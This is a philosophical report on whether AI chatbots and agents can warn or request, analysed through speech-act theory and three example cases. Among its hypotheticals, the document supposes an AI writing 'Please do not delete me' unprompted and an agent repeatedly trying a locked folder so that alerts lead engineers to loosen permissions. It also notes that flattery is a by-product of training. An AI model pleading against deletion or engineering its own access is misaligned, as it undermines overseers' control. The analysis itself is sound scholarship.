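# Can an AI System Warn or Request? Speech Acts, Uptake and Uncertain Intentions

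## Speech acts and the machines in question

A speech act is something a person does in saying something, such as warning, requesting, promising or apologising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* distinguishes it from a mere act of speech, which is any utterance of meaningful words. A man who murmurs "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in his sleep performs an act of speech without making a promise.

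In this report, an AI system is a program that runs on a large language model and produces text for an audience, either as a chatbot or as an agent that also acts through software tools. Such systems regularly write sentences worded as warnings and requests. Nobody is sure that the systems intend anything by these sentences, so it is unclear whether they warn and request or only produce the words a person would use to do so.

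### Austin's three acts

The study of speech acts dates from the middle of the twentieth century and owes most to J. L. Austin (1911–1960), a professor of moral philosophy at Oxford. Austin began with utterances that he called performative. Someone who says "I promise to meet you tomorrow" makes a promise by saying so, rather than describing one. Austin divided the ways performatives can fail into misfires and abuses. It is a misfire when a bystander declares an ocean liner the *Noam Chomsky*, because he has no authority to name it and so the ship remains unnamed. Someone who promises to come to lunch without intending to has still promised, but the promise is insincere, which makes it an abuse. By the same distinction, an AI system whose warning misfires has not warned at all, whereas one whose warning is an abuse has given a defective warning.

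Austin at first distinguished performatives from statements, which are true or false. EBSCO's *How to Do Things with Words by John Langshaw Austin*, a short guide to his lectures, explains why this distinction broke down. The performative "I warn you that the bull is about to charge" can be a false warning, and the statement "All Jack's children are bald" depends on Jack having children, much as a christening depends on somebody's authority. So partway through *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin announced a "fresh start" and asked what people do when they utter any sentence, and he found at least three acts.

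Suppose a farmer shouts "The bull is about to charge" to a walker halfway across his field. He performs a locutionary act by uttering words with a definite meaning. Austin divided this act into a phonetic act (making the noises), a phatic act (making them as words of a language, in its grammar) and a rhetic act (using the words with a definite sense and reference, so that "the bull" refers to this animal and "charge" means running at someone rather than asking for payment). In saying all this, the farmer also warns the walker, which is the illocutionary act. By saying it, he frightens her and gets her over the fence, which is the perlocutionary act. These distinctions have since acquired what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) calls "something like canonical status".

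An illocutionary act and a perlocutionary effect can each occur without the other. If the walker understands the farmer (that understanding is her "uptake") but strolls on, he has warned her without changing what she does. If a thunderclap sends her running, it has alarmed her, but nobody has warned her. A rough test for an illocutionary act is whether people can perform it by saying that they are performing it. Someone can warn by saying "I warn you", but can't convince by saying "I hereby convince you". An AI system can plainly alarm people and get them to do things, but so can a thunderclap, so perlocutionary effects alone can't show that a machine has warned anybody.

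### Force

The farmer's utterance is a warning, rather than a prediction or a joke, because of its force, which the words do not determine. A commentator at a bullring could use the same sentence to report what he sees, a landowner could use it to threaten a trespasser, and an actor could say it in rehearsal with no force at all. The sentence means the same each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "You'll be more punctual in the future", which might be a prediction, a command or a threat. Content can also stay the same while both grammar and force change. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share the content that the door is shut, but a speaker normally uses the first to ask about it, the second to order it and the third to assert it.

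Cohen objected in 1964 to the view that force is something over and above meaning. He argued that the meaning of "I promise to read that novel" already guarantees a promise, which would make a separate notion of force unnecessary. The sleeper is a counterexample, because his sentence has its full meaning but he makes no promise. A promise must also depend on something besides the words, such as the speaker's seriousness or the circumstances. Likewise, the words alone do not establish that a program printing "I warn you" has warned anyone.

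Philosophers disagree about what gives an utterance its force, and their theories fall into four main families. On conventional theories, which follow Austin, force comes from an accepted procedure in which certain words from the right person in the right setting count as the act. On intentional theories, which follow Paul Grice, it comes from a communicative intention, roughly an intention to affect an audience partly by getting them to recognise that intention. Expressive theories start from the state of mind that a speech act expresses, as an assertion expresses a belief (hence the oddity of "It's snowing, but I don't believe that it is"). On theories of norms or commitments, performing a speech act means changing what one is answerable for, so a person who asserts something has to stand by it. A machine might meet one of these standards and fall far short of another.

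### How a language model comes to write a warning

Much of the argument about machines depends on how they come to produce the words they do, and therefore on the stages in which they are built.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) describes how a language model starts out as a predictor of text. Software splits text into tokens, short strings of characters that need not be words, and gives each a number. In pre-training, the model receives an incomplete sequence and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the error. To generate text, the model picks a token from its probabilities, with some randomness, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

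Inside the model, each token starts as a fixed list of numbers, called a vector. The attention mechanism then mixes in information from the surrounding tokens. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives the example of "bank", which had a single vector in older systems whether the text was about rivers or loans. In current models, the vector changes with the context.

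Pre-training produces a model that continues text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers fine-tune it on narrower material, such as sample questions with good answers, and then on human feedback. People rate its outputs, developers build a "reward model" that predicts these ratings, and the language model is trained further to produce text that scores well. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that the scores attach to pieces of text and reflect what crowds of raters preferred, regardless of what the current user thinks or needs. Flattery is a known by-product of this training. A cautionary sentence from a chatbot may likewise be partly due to raters' preference for caution.

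Developers of recent systems add reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that passes its tests. The reward depends on the outcome rather than on a rater's taste in prose, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Anyone hoping to find something like a goal in a language model will probably look at this stage first, and an argument that considers only the raters leaves it out.

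The last ingredient is tool use, which turns a chatbot into an agent. Software around the model treats some of its output as commands to open a file, run a script or search a database, and feeds the results back to it as more text. Stone and Stojnić also mention system prompts (standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation), retrieved documents, and "thinking" models that write out reasoning steps before they answer.

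### Three cases

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to work on its software. The agent opens a migration, a script that alters the structure of a database, and then writes to the engineer in charge: "Do not run this migration; it will delete the customer table." This is the database warning. It resembles the farmer's shout in several ways. There is a danger, someone could be harmed by it, and the agent wrote the message after processing the file that contains the danger.

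Later the same agent finds it cannot open some files it needs for its user's task, and it writes, "Please give me read access to the log folder." We can call this the access request. The reader is in no danger, and the point of the message is to get her to do something. One may also wonder whether the request comes from the agent or from its user through the agent.

In the plea against deletion, a system writes "Please do not delete me" without anyone telling it to. The sentence serves no task and would benefit no user, so if it is a request, it is the system's own. But people have written many stories in which machines beg for their lives, and a system that predicts text may have learned the line from them.

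### Whether the words mean anything

Some philosophers would stop the inquiry here. If the strings a language model produces have no meaning, none of the three cases involves a locutionary act, and asking about force seems pointless.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, calls the difficulty the Problem of Bot Speech. Mallory argues that on nearly every major theory of how words get their meaning, chatbot output should have none. Chatbots lack the right causal ties to the things their words are supposed to name, they have no communicative intentions, and they don't follow conventions if doing so requires the freedom to do otherwise. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory's solution is that the output is literally meaningless, but users make believe that it is the speech of a fictional character. Make-believe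 can teach facts, as when a person finds Crotone on the map by picturing Italy as a boot. On this view, an engineer who heeds the database warning would be engaging in make-believe and would save a real table by doing so.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that language models' output has literal meaning, because they think literal meaning requires intentions. Their main example is "A bat is stuck in the window". Sita sees a piece of sports equipment there, mistakes it for the animal and says the sentence. Everyone around her takes her to mean the equipment, and on that reading she would be right. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people will judge that she said something false. They infer that what she had in mind determined what "bat" meant. They extend this to all expressions, since any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. They argue that language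 models lack even the unreflective intentions needed to determine meaning, and that users supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text.

One part of their case against the models looks weak. They say that a model cannot resolve the ambiguity of "bat" because it encodes the word in the same vector whether the text concerns mammals or cricket. Processing does start from the same vector, but attention then computes vectors that differ with context, as both Grindrod and Stone and Stojnić describe. Distinguishing the two senses still falls far short of intending either.

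Others think that the words keep their meaning even if the machine has no intentions. Steffen Koch has argued that models inherit reference from their training texts. On Saul Kripke's causal theory of reference, a name refers to a person through a chain of speakers that leads back to an original naming, and each new speaker joins the chain by intending to use the name as others did. Koch assumes that models have no intentions and holds that their design links them to the chain instead, because developers build them to keep using words as the training texts do and the models cannot do otherwise.

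Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, finds this needlessly controversial and too narrow, because it covers names and kind terms but not words like "if" or "all". Green instead draws on Austin's phatic act. Someone who knows no Swahili vocabulary can say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only which word is the noun and which is the verb. The words still mean that the dog barks, even if the speaker doesn't know that. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of those letters would contain no words, because grammar played no part in arranging it. Grammar clearly does play a part in producing a language model's output, so Green concludes that models perform phatic acts and that their words are real words with their usual meaning.

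In reply, Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, objects that phatic acts need intentions after all. Austin required a speaker to utter words *as* belonging to a language, and a cough that sounds just like "go" is not the word "go". Koch adds that a feel for grammar cannot connect a name to its bearer. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happens to have it, he has not referred to that person. This second point seems right, but it barely weakens Green's conclusion about machines, because a language model got the word "migration" from texts by people who used it to talk about migrations, rather than making it up. Green and Koch agree that the names in a model's output refer, and neither takes this to show that the model can warn. Green stays neutral on whether machines perform illocutionary acts, and Koch remarks that a person unable to issue warnings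 could still refer to things by name.

Stone and Stojnić argue from human error. A doctor means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends the message to the nurse, who carries out the patient's test at four. It would be bizarre, they say, to tell her that the message only seemed to mean something. A defender of intentions can fairly reply that the doctor did intend something by the sentence, only for another reader. Slips of the tongue are harder to answer this way. When someone trying to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat", "bat" has its ordinary meaning, although the speaker intended a different word. Stone and Stojnić conclude that conventional forms with the right history are enough for meaning, in people and machines alike, and they call meaning "a low bar".

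The dispute over whether language models use words meaningfully continues. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, observes that most parties agree about what the models do and disagree about how to interpret it, which may be why the dispute has lasted. When asking whether models can warn or request, though, it is reasonable to grant their words the ordinary meaning. Grindrod treats whether models use words meaningfully as a separate question from which speech acts they perform, and answering yes to the first leaves the second open. Denying meaning would also leave it open, because people can perform speech acts without words, as when a guest looks pointedly at his watch to indicate that it is time to leave. A sceptic about meaning would still have to ask whether a machine could warn with a string of characters as people warn with a red flag. On the assumption that the words have their ordinary meaning,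 "Do not run this migration; it will delete the customer table" can count as an English sentence about a migration and a table, and its second half is true or false. The sentence then has content, but its force, meaning which speech act it performs, if any, is still to be settled.

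## What warning and requesting each require

John Searle, a student of Austin's, gave the best-known definitions of warning and requesting. In *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), a chapter of his book *Speech Acts*, he listed conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a promise without defects. He then drew up shorter lists for several other acts, including these two.

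Each list has four kinds of condition. A teaching module from Hong Kong Polytechnic University puts them in plain terms. The propositional content condition concerns what the speaker has to say, the preparatory conditions what must be so beforehand, the sincerity condition the speaker's attitude, and the essential condition the situation that the utterance creates. For warning and requesting, they come to this:

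| Condition | Warning | Requesting |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional content | A future event or state, E | A future act of the hearer, A |
| Preparatory | There is reason to believe that E will occur and is against the hearer's interest. It is not obvious to both speaker and hearer that E will occur. | The hearer is able to do A, and the speaker believes so. It is not obvious to both that the hearer would do A anyway. |
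| Sincerity | The speaker believes that E is against the hearer's best interest. | The speaker wants the hearer to do A. |
| Essential | The utterance counts as an undertaking that E is against the hearer's best interest. | The utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do A. |

"Undertaking" is Searle's word, and it means roughly that the speaker vouches for the claim.

Searle allowed that a speaker may fail to meet one of these conditions "and yet the act will have been performed nonetheless". Bach and Harnish, in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts*, therefore separate success conditions, which must be met for the act to be performed at all, from felicity conditions, whose failure only makes the act defective. They count the propositional content and essential conditions as success conditions and the sincerity condition as a felicity condition. They think preparatory conditions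 are success conditions for some acts and felicity conditions for others.

Warning seems to depend more on a link to harm than on telling people something they don't know. Tobacco companies print warnings of a danger that almost every smoker knows about, so a warning can be about a danger that is obvious to everyone. But someone who says "I warn you that you are about to inherit a fortune" is joking, unless he thinks the money will bring trouble.

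### Informing and directing

A speaker can warn a skater by describing a danger ("The ice is thin") or by telling her what to do about it ("Keep off the ice"). Searle and Vanderveken (1985), in *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, treat "warn" as ambiguous between an assertive (telling the hearer how things are) and a directive (trying to get the hearer to do something). English grammar allows both uses, since one can warn someone *that* the train will be late or *to* stay away.

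They define an assertive warning as asserting something while presupposing that it is bad for the hearer. In a directive warning, the speaker suggests that the hearer do something and implies that things will go badly for him otherwise. (Their formula for the directive kind seems to contain a slip, because it makes the recommended act itself bad for the hearer, but their prose is clear.) The assertive definition also removes a difficulty in Searle's earlier list, which requires a future event, whereas a warning that the ice is thin describes the present. Searle could answer that the event is the skater's falling through the ice, but dropping the requirement is simpler.

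It is less clear whether a warning that informs must also be an attempt to direct the hearer. In 1969 Searle thought that warning was more like advising than requesting, and that it need not be an attempt to get the hearer to take evasive action. Searle and Vanderveken say that the speaker normally does want the hearer to act on the information, and Bach and Harnish classify warning as a directive. But a nurse who says "This will sting" with the needle already at a patient's arm has surely warned him, although he can do nothing except brace himself. This favours Searle's original view. Bach and Harnish's classification also matters less than it might seem, because even on their account a warner expresses a belief that the hearer has sufficient reason to do something, while a requester expresses a desire.

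The database warning is of both kinds. "Do not run this migration" directs the engineer, and "it will delete the customer table" informs her of the reason.

### Neighbouring acts

A prediction also concerns the future, and Searle and Vanderveken add that the person making it presupposes some evidence. But a prediction need not be about anything bad. "Prices will fall next month" could be a prediction to an economist and a warning to someone about to buy a house. Advice differs from a warning because an adviser presupposes that what he recommends is good for the hearer. A speaker can warn and advise together, as when the farmer tells the walker that the bull is about to charge and that she should get out of the field.

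Threats belong to another family, the commissives, in which speakers commit themselves to doing something. A threat commits the speaker to doing something bad to the hearer, but a speaker can warn of a danger they have no control over. "I warn you to stay away from my wife" is one of Searle and Vanderveken's examples of a directive warning, and most people would also hear it as a threat. It can be both because the danger is what the speaker might do to the hearer.

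Searle and Vanderveken distinguish requests from related speech acts mainly by how the speaker tries to get the hearer to act. A request leaves the hearer the option of refusing, whereas a speaker who gives an order invokes power or authority over the hearer and leaves no such option. Someone who begs makes a humble request and expresses a stronger desire. A question is a request that the hearer perform a speech act in reply, usually an assertion. If the agent had written "Which folder holds the logs?", it would have been requesting an answer rather than access.

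Bach and Harnish hold that a speaker making a request expresses a desire and intends the hearer to act at least partly because of that desire. A speaker giving an order expresses the belief that his utterance, given his authority, is sufficient reason for the hearer to act. He need not express any desire, and he may obviously not care whether the hearer acts. A system without desires would therefore be worse placed to request than to order, although it would need some authority over people to give them orders.

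Kim, in *How to Guide with Words*, describes moral advice as a "hearer-first" directive, which aims to guide people for their own sake and for the sake of morality while respecting their autonomy. A directive warning, like advice, puts the hearer first, whereas a request usually puts first the wishes of the speaker or of someone the speaker represents.

A request is hardest to distinguish from the mere display of a need. A father who fetches a bottle when his hungry baby cries isn't granting a request. Even a deliberate display need not be a request. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker asks a smoker whether he intends to quit. She may be deliberately showing her hope that he will, without suggesting that he do so. To suggest or request something indirectly, she would have to intend her question as a suggestion or request and make that intention manifest.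 Similarly, if an agent prints only "Cannot read the log folder", an engineer who then changes the permissions may be responding to the obstacle rather than to a request. "Please give me read access" at least has the form of a request.

### Gauges and smoke alarms

In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) use the idea of a signal to describe what machines do when they convey information without performing speech acts. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where a signal is a trait or behaviour designed to convey information. This kind of design doesn't require intentions. Natural selection designed the bright skin of an Amazonian tree frog to signal that the frog is toxic, while engineers designed the tyre-pressure gauge to signal pressure. Signals can also mislead. If a mutant frog has the bright skin but no poison, its skin still signals toxicity.

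Some machines signal in sentences. Green and Michel give a sufficient condition for this, which they call verbal signalling. Suppose a system that generates natural language

1. is designed to convey the information encoded by the sentences it produces, and
2. produces an indicative sentence S.

It then verbally signals the information that S encodes.

A smoke alarm signals fire much as the gauge signals pressure, and an alarm with a recorded voice would do so in words. Green and Michel deny that this is a speech act, on the grounds that speech acts such as promises and assertions are widely thought to require intentions, which many people hesitate to ascribe to machines. This is a weak reason when the need for intentions is itself in dispute. But an alarm's signal also differs from a speech act in a way that doesn't depend on that dispute. A speaker can take back a speech act, as the Stanford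 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, following Marina Sbisà. Someone who has warned the neighbours about a gas leak can withdraw the warning when he finds that he was wrong, and he then no longer stands behind it. An alarm set off by burnt toast can fall silent, but this withdraws nothing, because the alarm never vouched for there being a fire and so, in Searle's terms, fails the essential condition.

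The database warning contains an indicative clause, "it will delete the customer table". If the coding agent is designed to convey the information in its sentences, it verbally signals that the migration will delete the table. It is debatable whether the agent is designed this way. A model fresh from pre-training is built to continue text, not to inform anyone. When developers then train the model to report accurately on code, and a company deploys it to do so, the result is much closer to the kind of design Green and Michel have in mind.

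Their condition does not cover the rest of the message. "Do not run this migration", "Please give me read access to the log folder" and "Please do not delete me" are all imperatives. Because the condition is only sufficient, it does not rule out signalling with imperatives. Still, it gives a fairly modest description of what a machine's informative warning might be, and no comparable description of its request.

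### Warning without meaning to

People say that dark clouds warned them of rain, or that a scream warned the climbers below. Searle and Vanderveken call "warn" a hybrid verb because it names something that can be a speech act but need not be. They explain that a warning is aimed at producing an effect on a hearer, and that things other than speech acts can produce the same effect. "Remind" and "threaten" are also hybrids, but "command" is not. "Request" seems to belong with "command". A wilting plant may get its owner to water it, but it requests water only figuratively.

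Requests may not need words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that Searle considered the case of a dog requesting to be let outside. If that is a request, it is presumably because the dog wants to go out and is trying to get someone to open the door.

So one can warn without meaning to in the hybrid sense, though this is not very interesting. An unintended illocutionary act of warning is harder to find. Suppose a man on a bench remarks to his wife that the ice is thin this year, and a skater behind them overhears and turns back. The man did not warn the skater, because he did not know she was there. His remark warned her only in the sense that clouds do.

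Now suppose he says it to the skater herself, as small talk, without thinking that she might go out on the lake. She does, and later complains that nobody warned her. He could fairly reply that he told her the ice was thin. One may conclude from this that he warned her without meaning to. On Searle and Vanderveken's definition, however, he only made an assertion, because he did not presuppose that the thin ice was bad for her, and the assertion then served her as a warning. This description seems better to me than the alternative only in one respect, but it is an important one:

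 it accounts for his reply, which appeals to what he told her. Either way, the case rests on an assertion that he did mean to make, and a machine may have no intended assertion to fall back on.

### The three cases, condition by condition

The coding agent has little trouble meeting the propositional content condition. Its warning is hypothetical, since the table will be lost only if the engineer runs the script. Searle's entry covers only categorical warnings, but he remarked that most warnings are probably hypothetical, of the form "if you do not do this, that will happen". The access request concerns a future act by the engineer, as the condition for requests requires.

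The plea against deletion, "Please do not delete me", is less definite. "Me" might refer to the current conversation, the running program or the file of weights behind it, and a reader who wanted to grant the plea would have to know which to keep. People make vague requests too, though, and the context may make this one clear enough, as when an operator has just announced that she will erase the weights.

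Most of the preparatory conditions concern the world rather than the speaker, so anyone can check them. The engineer can open the migration and find the command that removes the table. Her company needs its customer records, and she was about to run the script, so the danger was not obvious to her. In the access request, she has the rights to open the folder and probably would not have done so without being asked. The one exception is Searle's requirement that the speaker *believe* the hearer can do what is requested.

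Whether the plea meets the conditions for a request depends largely on who is reading it. An operator can spare the system, but a member of the public chatting with it probably cannot. If nobody was planning to delete the system, the plea is for something that would have happened anyway. A plea that fails these conditions can still be a request, as when someone begs a stranger for something the stranger cannot give.

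The sincerity condition concerns the system rather than the world. For its warning to be sincere, the agent would have to believe that losing the table is against the engineer's interest, and for its request to be sincere, it would have to want access to the folder. The system that writes the plea would have to want not to be deleted. Whether AI systems have beliefs or desires at all is a separate and unsettled question.

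Whether the essential condition is met is also unsettled in all three cases. The contents of a script can establish that there is a danger, but not that a sentence about it counts as vouching for anything. Likewise, the engineer's power to grant access does not make a string of words an attempt to obtain it. Searle's phrase "counts as" does not specify what makes an utterance count. Explaining that requires a further theory, which might appeal to an intention, a convention or a commitment.

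### Belief and desire

Sincere warning and sincere requesting call for different attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the checkout the two lists are identical, but the shopper is supposed to make his trolley match his list, while the detective is supposed to make his list match the trolley. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. An informative warning is like the detective's list, because it is mistaken if the world is not as the speaker says. A request is like the shopper's list, and if the hearer refuses it, it is unfulfilled but not mistaken.

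A warning, like a belief, is supposed to fit the world, while a request, like a desire, is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. A sincere warning therefore requires a belief about the hearer's interests. The speaker must have some grasp of what would be bad for her, but he need not be fond of her. Bach and Harnish remark that someone who gives advice or a warning may not care whether the hearer follows it, and a landlord who dislikes his tenant can sincerely warn him about a loose stair because the law requires it. So sincere warning requires only this minimal concern for the hearer. A sincere request doesn't require even that, but it does require the speaker to want something.

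Neither attitude has to come with a feeling. Green and Michel class beliefs as cognitive states and desires as conative ones, and argue that both kinds can occur without there being anything it is like to have them. A system would not fail the sincerity condition merely because it felt no alarm about the customer table or no longing for the log folder.

Because a warning expresses a belief and a request expresses a desire, a request loses more if the speaker lacks the attitude. On Bach and Harnish's account, a requester offers his own desire as a reason to act, while a warner expresses his belief that the hearer has a reason, namely the danger. Suppose the coding agent has no beliefs or desires. The migration would still delete the table, so the engineer would still have the same reason not to run it. The access request would lose whatever reason the agent's desire provided, although the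 user's unfinished task might supply another. The plea would lose the most, because the system's desire to continue was the main reason it seemed to offer.

### Insincere warnings and requests

Insincere warnings and requests are still warnings and requests, and Austin calls them abuses. A seller who tells a hesitant buyer "I warn you, someone else is coming to see it at four" has warned the buyer even if he made the other person up. Similarly, a manager who asks a colleague to comment on a draft has made a request even if she hopes he will be too busy. The colleague can grant or refuse it, and if he spends his evening on the draft, she can't claim that she never asked.

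Bach and Harnish hold that to express an attitude is to intend the hearer to take one's utterance as a reason to believe that one has it. A speaker can intend this without having the attitude or any hope of being believed. They imagine a man who says he has not been drinking, with alcohol on his breath and an empty bottle at his feet. He and his hearer both know he is lying. He has still stated that he has not been drinking, because his saying so is some reason to believe him, even though the bottle is much stronger evidence against him. He also has to have made a statement for it to be insincere.

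A system with no beliefs might be unable to warn, even though warning doesn't require sincerity. The seller and the manager each lack one attitude on one occasion, but they still intend to be taken as believing or wanting something. On Bach and Harnish's account, this intention makes their utterances a warning and a request. A system that could never have a belief or a desire might be unable to form that intention. Its "warnings" would then express nothing, so they would be misfires rather than insincere warnings.

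A system could, at least in principle, have one of the two incapacities without the other. It might intend its readers to think certain things while lacking the desires its requests express, and on this account it could make real requests that were never sincere. So if Bach and Harnish are right, the agent can warn the engineer without believing that the migration is dangerous, but it must intend her to take its words as a reason to think that it believes so.

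## Whether a speaker needs communicative intentions

The intention Bach and Harnish require of a speaker is unusual because it concerns how the hearer will take the speaker's own attitudes. The idea goes back to Paul Grice, another Oxford philosopher. Grice wanted to explain meaning rather than speech acts, but his colleague P. F. Strawson later applied the idea to acts such as warning. Much of the case against machine speakers depends on this idea.

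### Grice's three intentions

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, starts from two uses of the verb "mean". If someone's spots mean measles, then he has measles. But three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and it is half empty. The rings have what Grice called non-natural meaning, and somebody meant something by them.

Grice thought that habit could not fully explain what the rings mean, even if conductors have learned to ring when the bus is full and passengers have learned what to expect when they hear it. People tend to put on a tail coat when they are going to a dance, and anyone who sees them do it can draw the right conclusion, but nobody means by putting on a tail coat that he is going to a dance. The example is a problem for any quick defence of machines. A language model's cautionary sentences may tend to appear when there is danger, and readers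 may have learned to rely on them, but on Grice's view that is not enough for the model to have meant anything.

An account of meaning based on habit leaves out the speaker's intention, and Grice worked out which intention matters by testing candidates. Someone who plants another man's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to believe that its owner is the murderer. But he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, because he hopes the detective will not notice his intention. An open intention is not enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but he is letting her know it rather than telling her.

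Grice found the difference by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A man who sees a photograph of his wife being too familiar with somebody else will become suspicious, whether a friend shows it to him or he comes across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will make him suspicious only if he thinks the friend drew it to inform him, and was not just doodling. His suspicion then depends partly on recognizing the friend's intention.

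So, on Grice's account, a speaker means something by an utterance if he intends

1. to produce a certain response in an audience,
2. the audience to recognise intention 1, and
3. this recognition to be at least part of the audience's reason for the response.

For Grice, the response a speaker intends can be an action as well as a belief. He imagines wanting to get rid of a greedy visitor. If he threw a pound note out of the window so that the visitor would run after it, he would not mean anything by throwing it. If he pointed to the door, he would mean something, because he would be relying on the visitor to recognise what he wanted. The intended response must also be one that people can have reasons for. Grice imagines someone who blushes whenever he recognises that a special grunt is intended to make him blush. Recognising the intention causes the blush but gives him no reason for it, so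 Grice would not say that the grunt meant anything.

### Strawson on warnings and requests

Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, thought Grice's three intentions were not quite enough for communication. His counterexample is a man who arranges fake evidence while somebody watches him. The man knows about the watcher, but the watcher does not know that he knows. The man expects the watcher to reason: "He wants me to believe this, and he wouldn't want that unless it were true." He has all three of Grice's intentions, but he is not telling the watcher anything, because he is hiding part of what he intends. Strawson therefore added a fourth intention, that the audience should recognise intention 2. He suspected that someone ingenious could find cases that call for a fifth or a sixth. The speaker must not hide any of the relevant intentions. Strawson therefore did not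 count insinuating as an illocutionary act, because someone who insinuates something wants his hearer only to suspect his intention.

Strawson then used these intentions to explain force. A man who merely informs a skater that the ice is thin may hope that she will turn back, but he leaves it to her new belief to bring that about. If he warns her, he also intends her to be on her guard, and he intends her to recognise this. A request has a simpler target, since its intended response is just the action. Applied to the coding agent, the analysis looks like this:

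| The agent intends that | Database warning | Access request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. the engineer respond | She believes that the migration will delete the customer table, and is on her guard against it. | She gives the agent read access to the log folder. |
| 2. she recognise intention 1 | She sees that the agent is trying to make her believe this and take care. | She sees that the agent is trying to get her to give it access. |
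| 3. this recognition count as a reason | It is part of her reason for believing the agent and taking care. | It is part of her reason for giving access. |
| 4. she recognise intention 2 | She sees that the agent wants her to see what it is trying to do. | The same. |

If the engineer opens the script and finds the command herself, she may no longer need to rely on what the agent told her. The agent's message was still a warning, because people can intend things they fail to achieve.

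The agent could get the same results without meaning anything. If it copied the command that removes the table into the engineer's window without comment, she would be in the position of the man with the photograph, since the command would alarm her no matter how it got there. As with the pound note, the agent could also get access to the folder without asking for it. It might try to open the folder a hundred times, because failed attempts set off an alert and engineers often respond to such alerts by loosening the permissions.

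Strawson observed that "Don't go" may be a request or an entreaty. In an entreaty, the speaker also intends the hearer to recognise that he passionately or desperately wishes her to stay, and he usually hopes that this will move her. "Please do not delete me" reads as an entreaty. If it is one, the system must intend the operator to recognise how much it wants to continue.

### Redoubling at bridge

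Austin said that illocutionary acts are conventional, and Strawson agreed about some of them. A jury foreman who says "guilty" at the right moment brings in a verdict because the law has a procedure in which that word has that effect. An umpire gives a batsman out in much the same way, which a spectator can't do by shouting "Out!" Marrying a couple and bidding at bridge are conventional too, because none of these acts could exist without the practices they are part of.

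Strawson denied that warning depends on a special convention. A man who tells a skater "The ice over there is very thin" follows only the conventions that give his words their meaning. People can also entreat someone without using a conventional gesture such as kneeling with raised arms. In these cases, the utterance's force as a warning or entreaty has to come from the speaker's intention.

The two kinds of act also fail differently. If the umpire gives the batsman out and everyone follows the rules, the batsman is out. But the skater can fully understand the warning and skate on without breaking any rule.

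Even in conventional cases, the speaker normally has an intention. A bridge player who redoubles, for example, intends to advance the game and intends the others to see this. But a player might let the word "redouble" slip without meaning to. Strawson says that if the play is strict, the player has then redoubled, or the others may hold him to it. He writes that "forms can take charge" when the intention is missing, but he regards such cases as deviant and remarks that honest players would not invite back someone who kept doing this.

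A bridge program that prints "redouble" at the right moment therefore has a fairly good claim to have redoubled, whether or not it intends anything. On Strawson's division, machines could make bids, and perhaps perform marriages if the law gave them the authority, but could not warn anyone about thin ice.

Strawson left a possible way round this. Some people have the job of giving out information or advice and openly do not care whether anyone accepts it. Such a speaker is sometimes only the "mouthpiece" of another body, whose intentions are behind the words. Grice discussed the similar case of a traffic light. He was inclined to say that the change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but found it unnatural to say that the local authority meant this by that particular change. He said there seemed to be "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". If the intentions behind the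 database warning are the company's or the developer's, the agent might not need any, but then the engineer may not have received a warning from the agent itself.

### Goals from outside

The shortest argument against machine speakers does not mention Grice at all. It has three premises:

1. To be a speaker, one must be able to perform illocutionary acts.
2. Performing illocutionary acts requires intentions.
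3. Language models have no intentions.

It follows that language models are not speakers. Premise 1 is little more than a definition. Premise 2 rests on the claims that speaking is a way of acting and that what a person does counts as an action only if it is intentional under some description. The second claim is a common view in the philosophy of action, due to Donald Davidson. The bridge player who redoubles unwittingly is an exception, but exceptions in bridge don't undermine an argument about warning.

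Premise 3 needs the most support, and Kant's distinction between artefacts and living things can supply it. A watchmaker decides what a watch is for, so showing the right time is the watchmaker's goal, not the watch's. The watch does not repair itself or produce other watches. A living thing, by contrast, organises the matter it consists of and keeps itself going, so survival is in some sense its own goal. Language models seem to resemble the watch. Their developers decide that they should predict text or please raters, and being a model does not in itself involve doing anything to stay in existence. Sceptics add that a model can malfunction but cannot get something wrong on purpose.

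A language model is less like a watch than this suggests. A watchmaker shapes and places every wheel, but nobody writes the rules a model uses to tell the two senses of "bat" apart. Training produces those rules, and developers may not know what they are. A Kantian can accept this and reply that finding one's own means is different from setting one's own ends.

The harder problem for premise 3 is that a goal can come from outside and still be one's own. Suppose a sergeant orders a private to warn a village about a flood. The private didn't choose this goal, and may even resent it, but he certainly intends to warn the villagers. The Kantian will answer that the private could have refused, and that he obeys for the sake of other things he wants. That is a good reason to hold him responsible for what he does, but less clearly a reason to think he would have no intention if he could not refuse.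 People don't choose to feel hungry either, and a hungry person still intends to eat. Self-maintenance is also far from enough for communicative intentions, since a bacterium keeps itself alive without intending to tell anyone anything. So the argument needs a further premise, that only something with goals of its own can take on goals from others, and this is not obvious.

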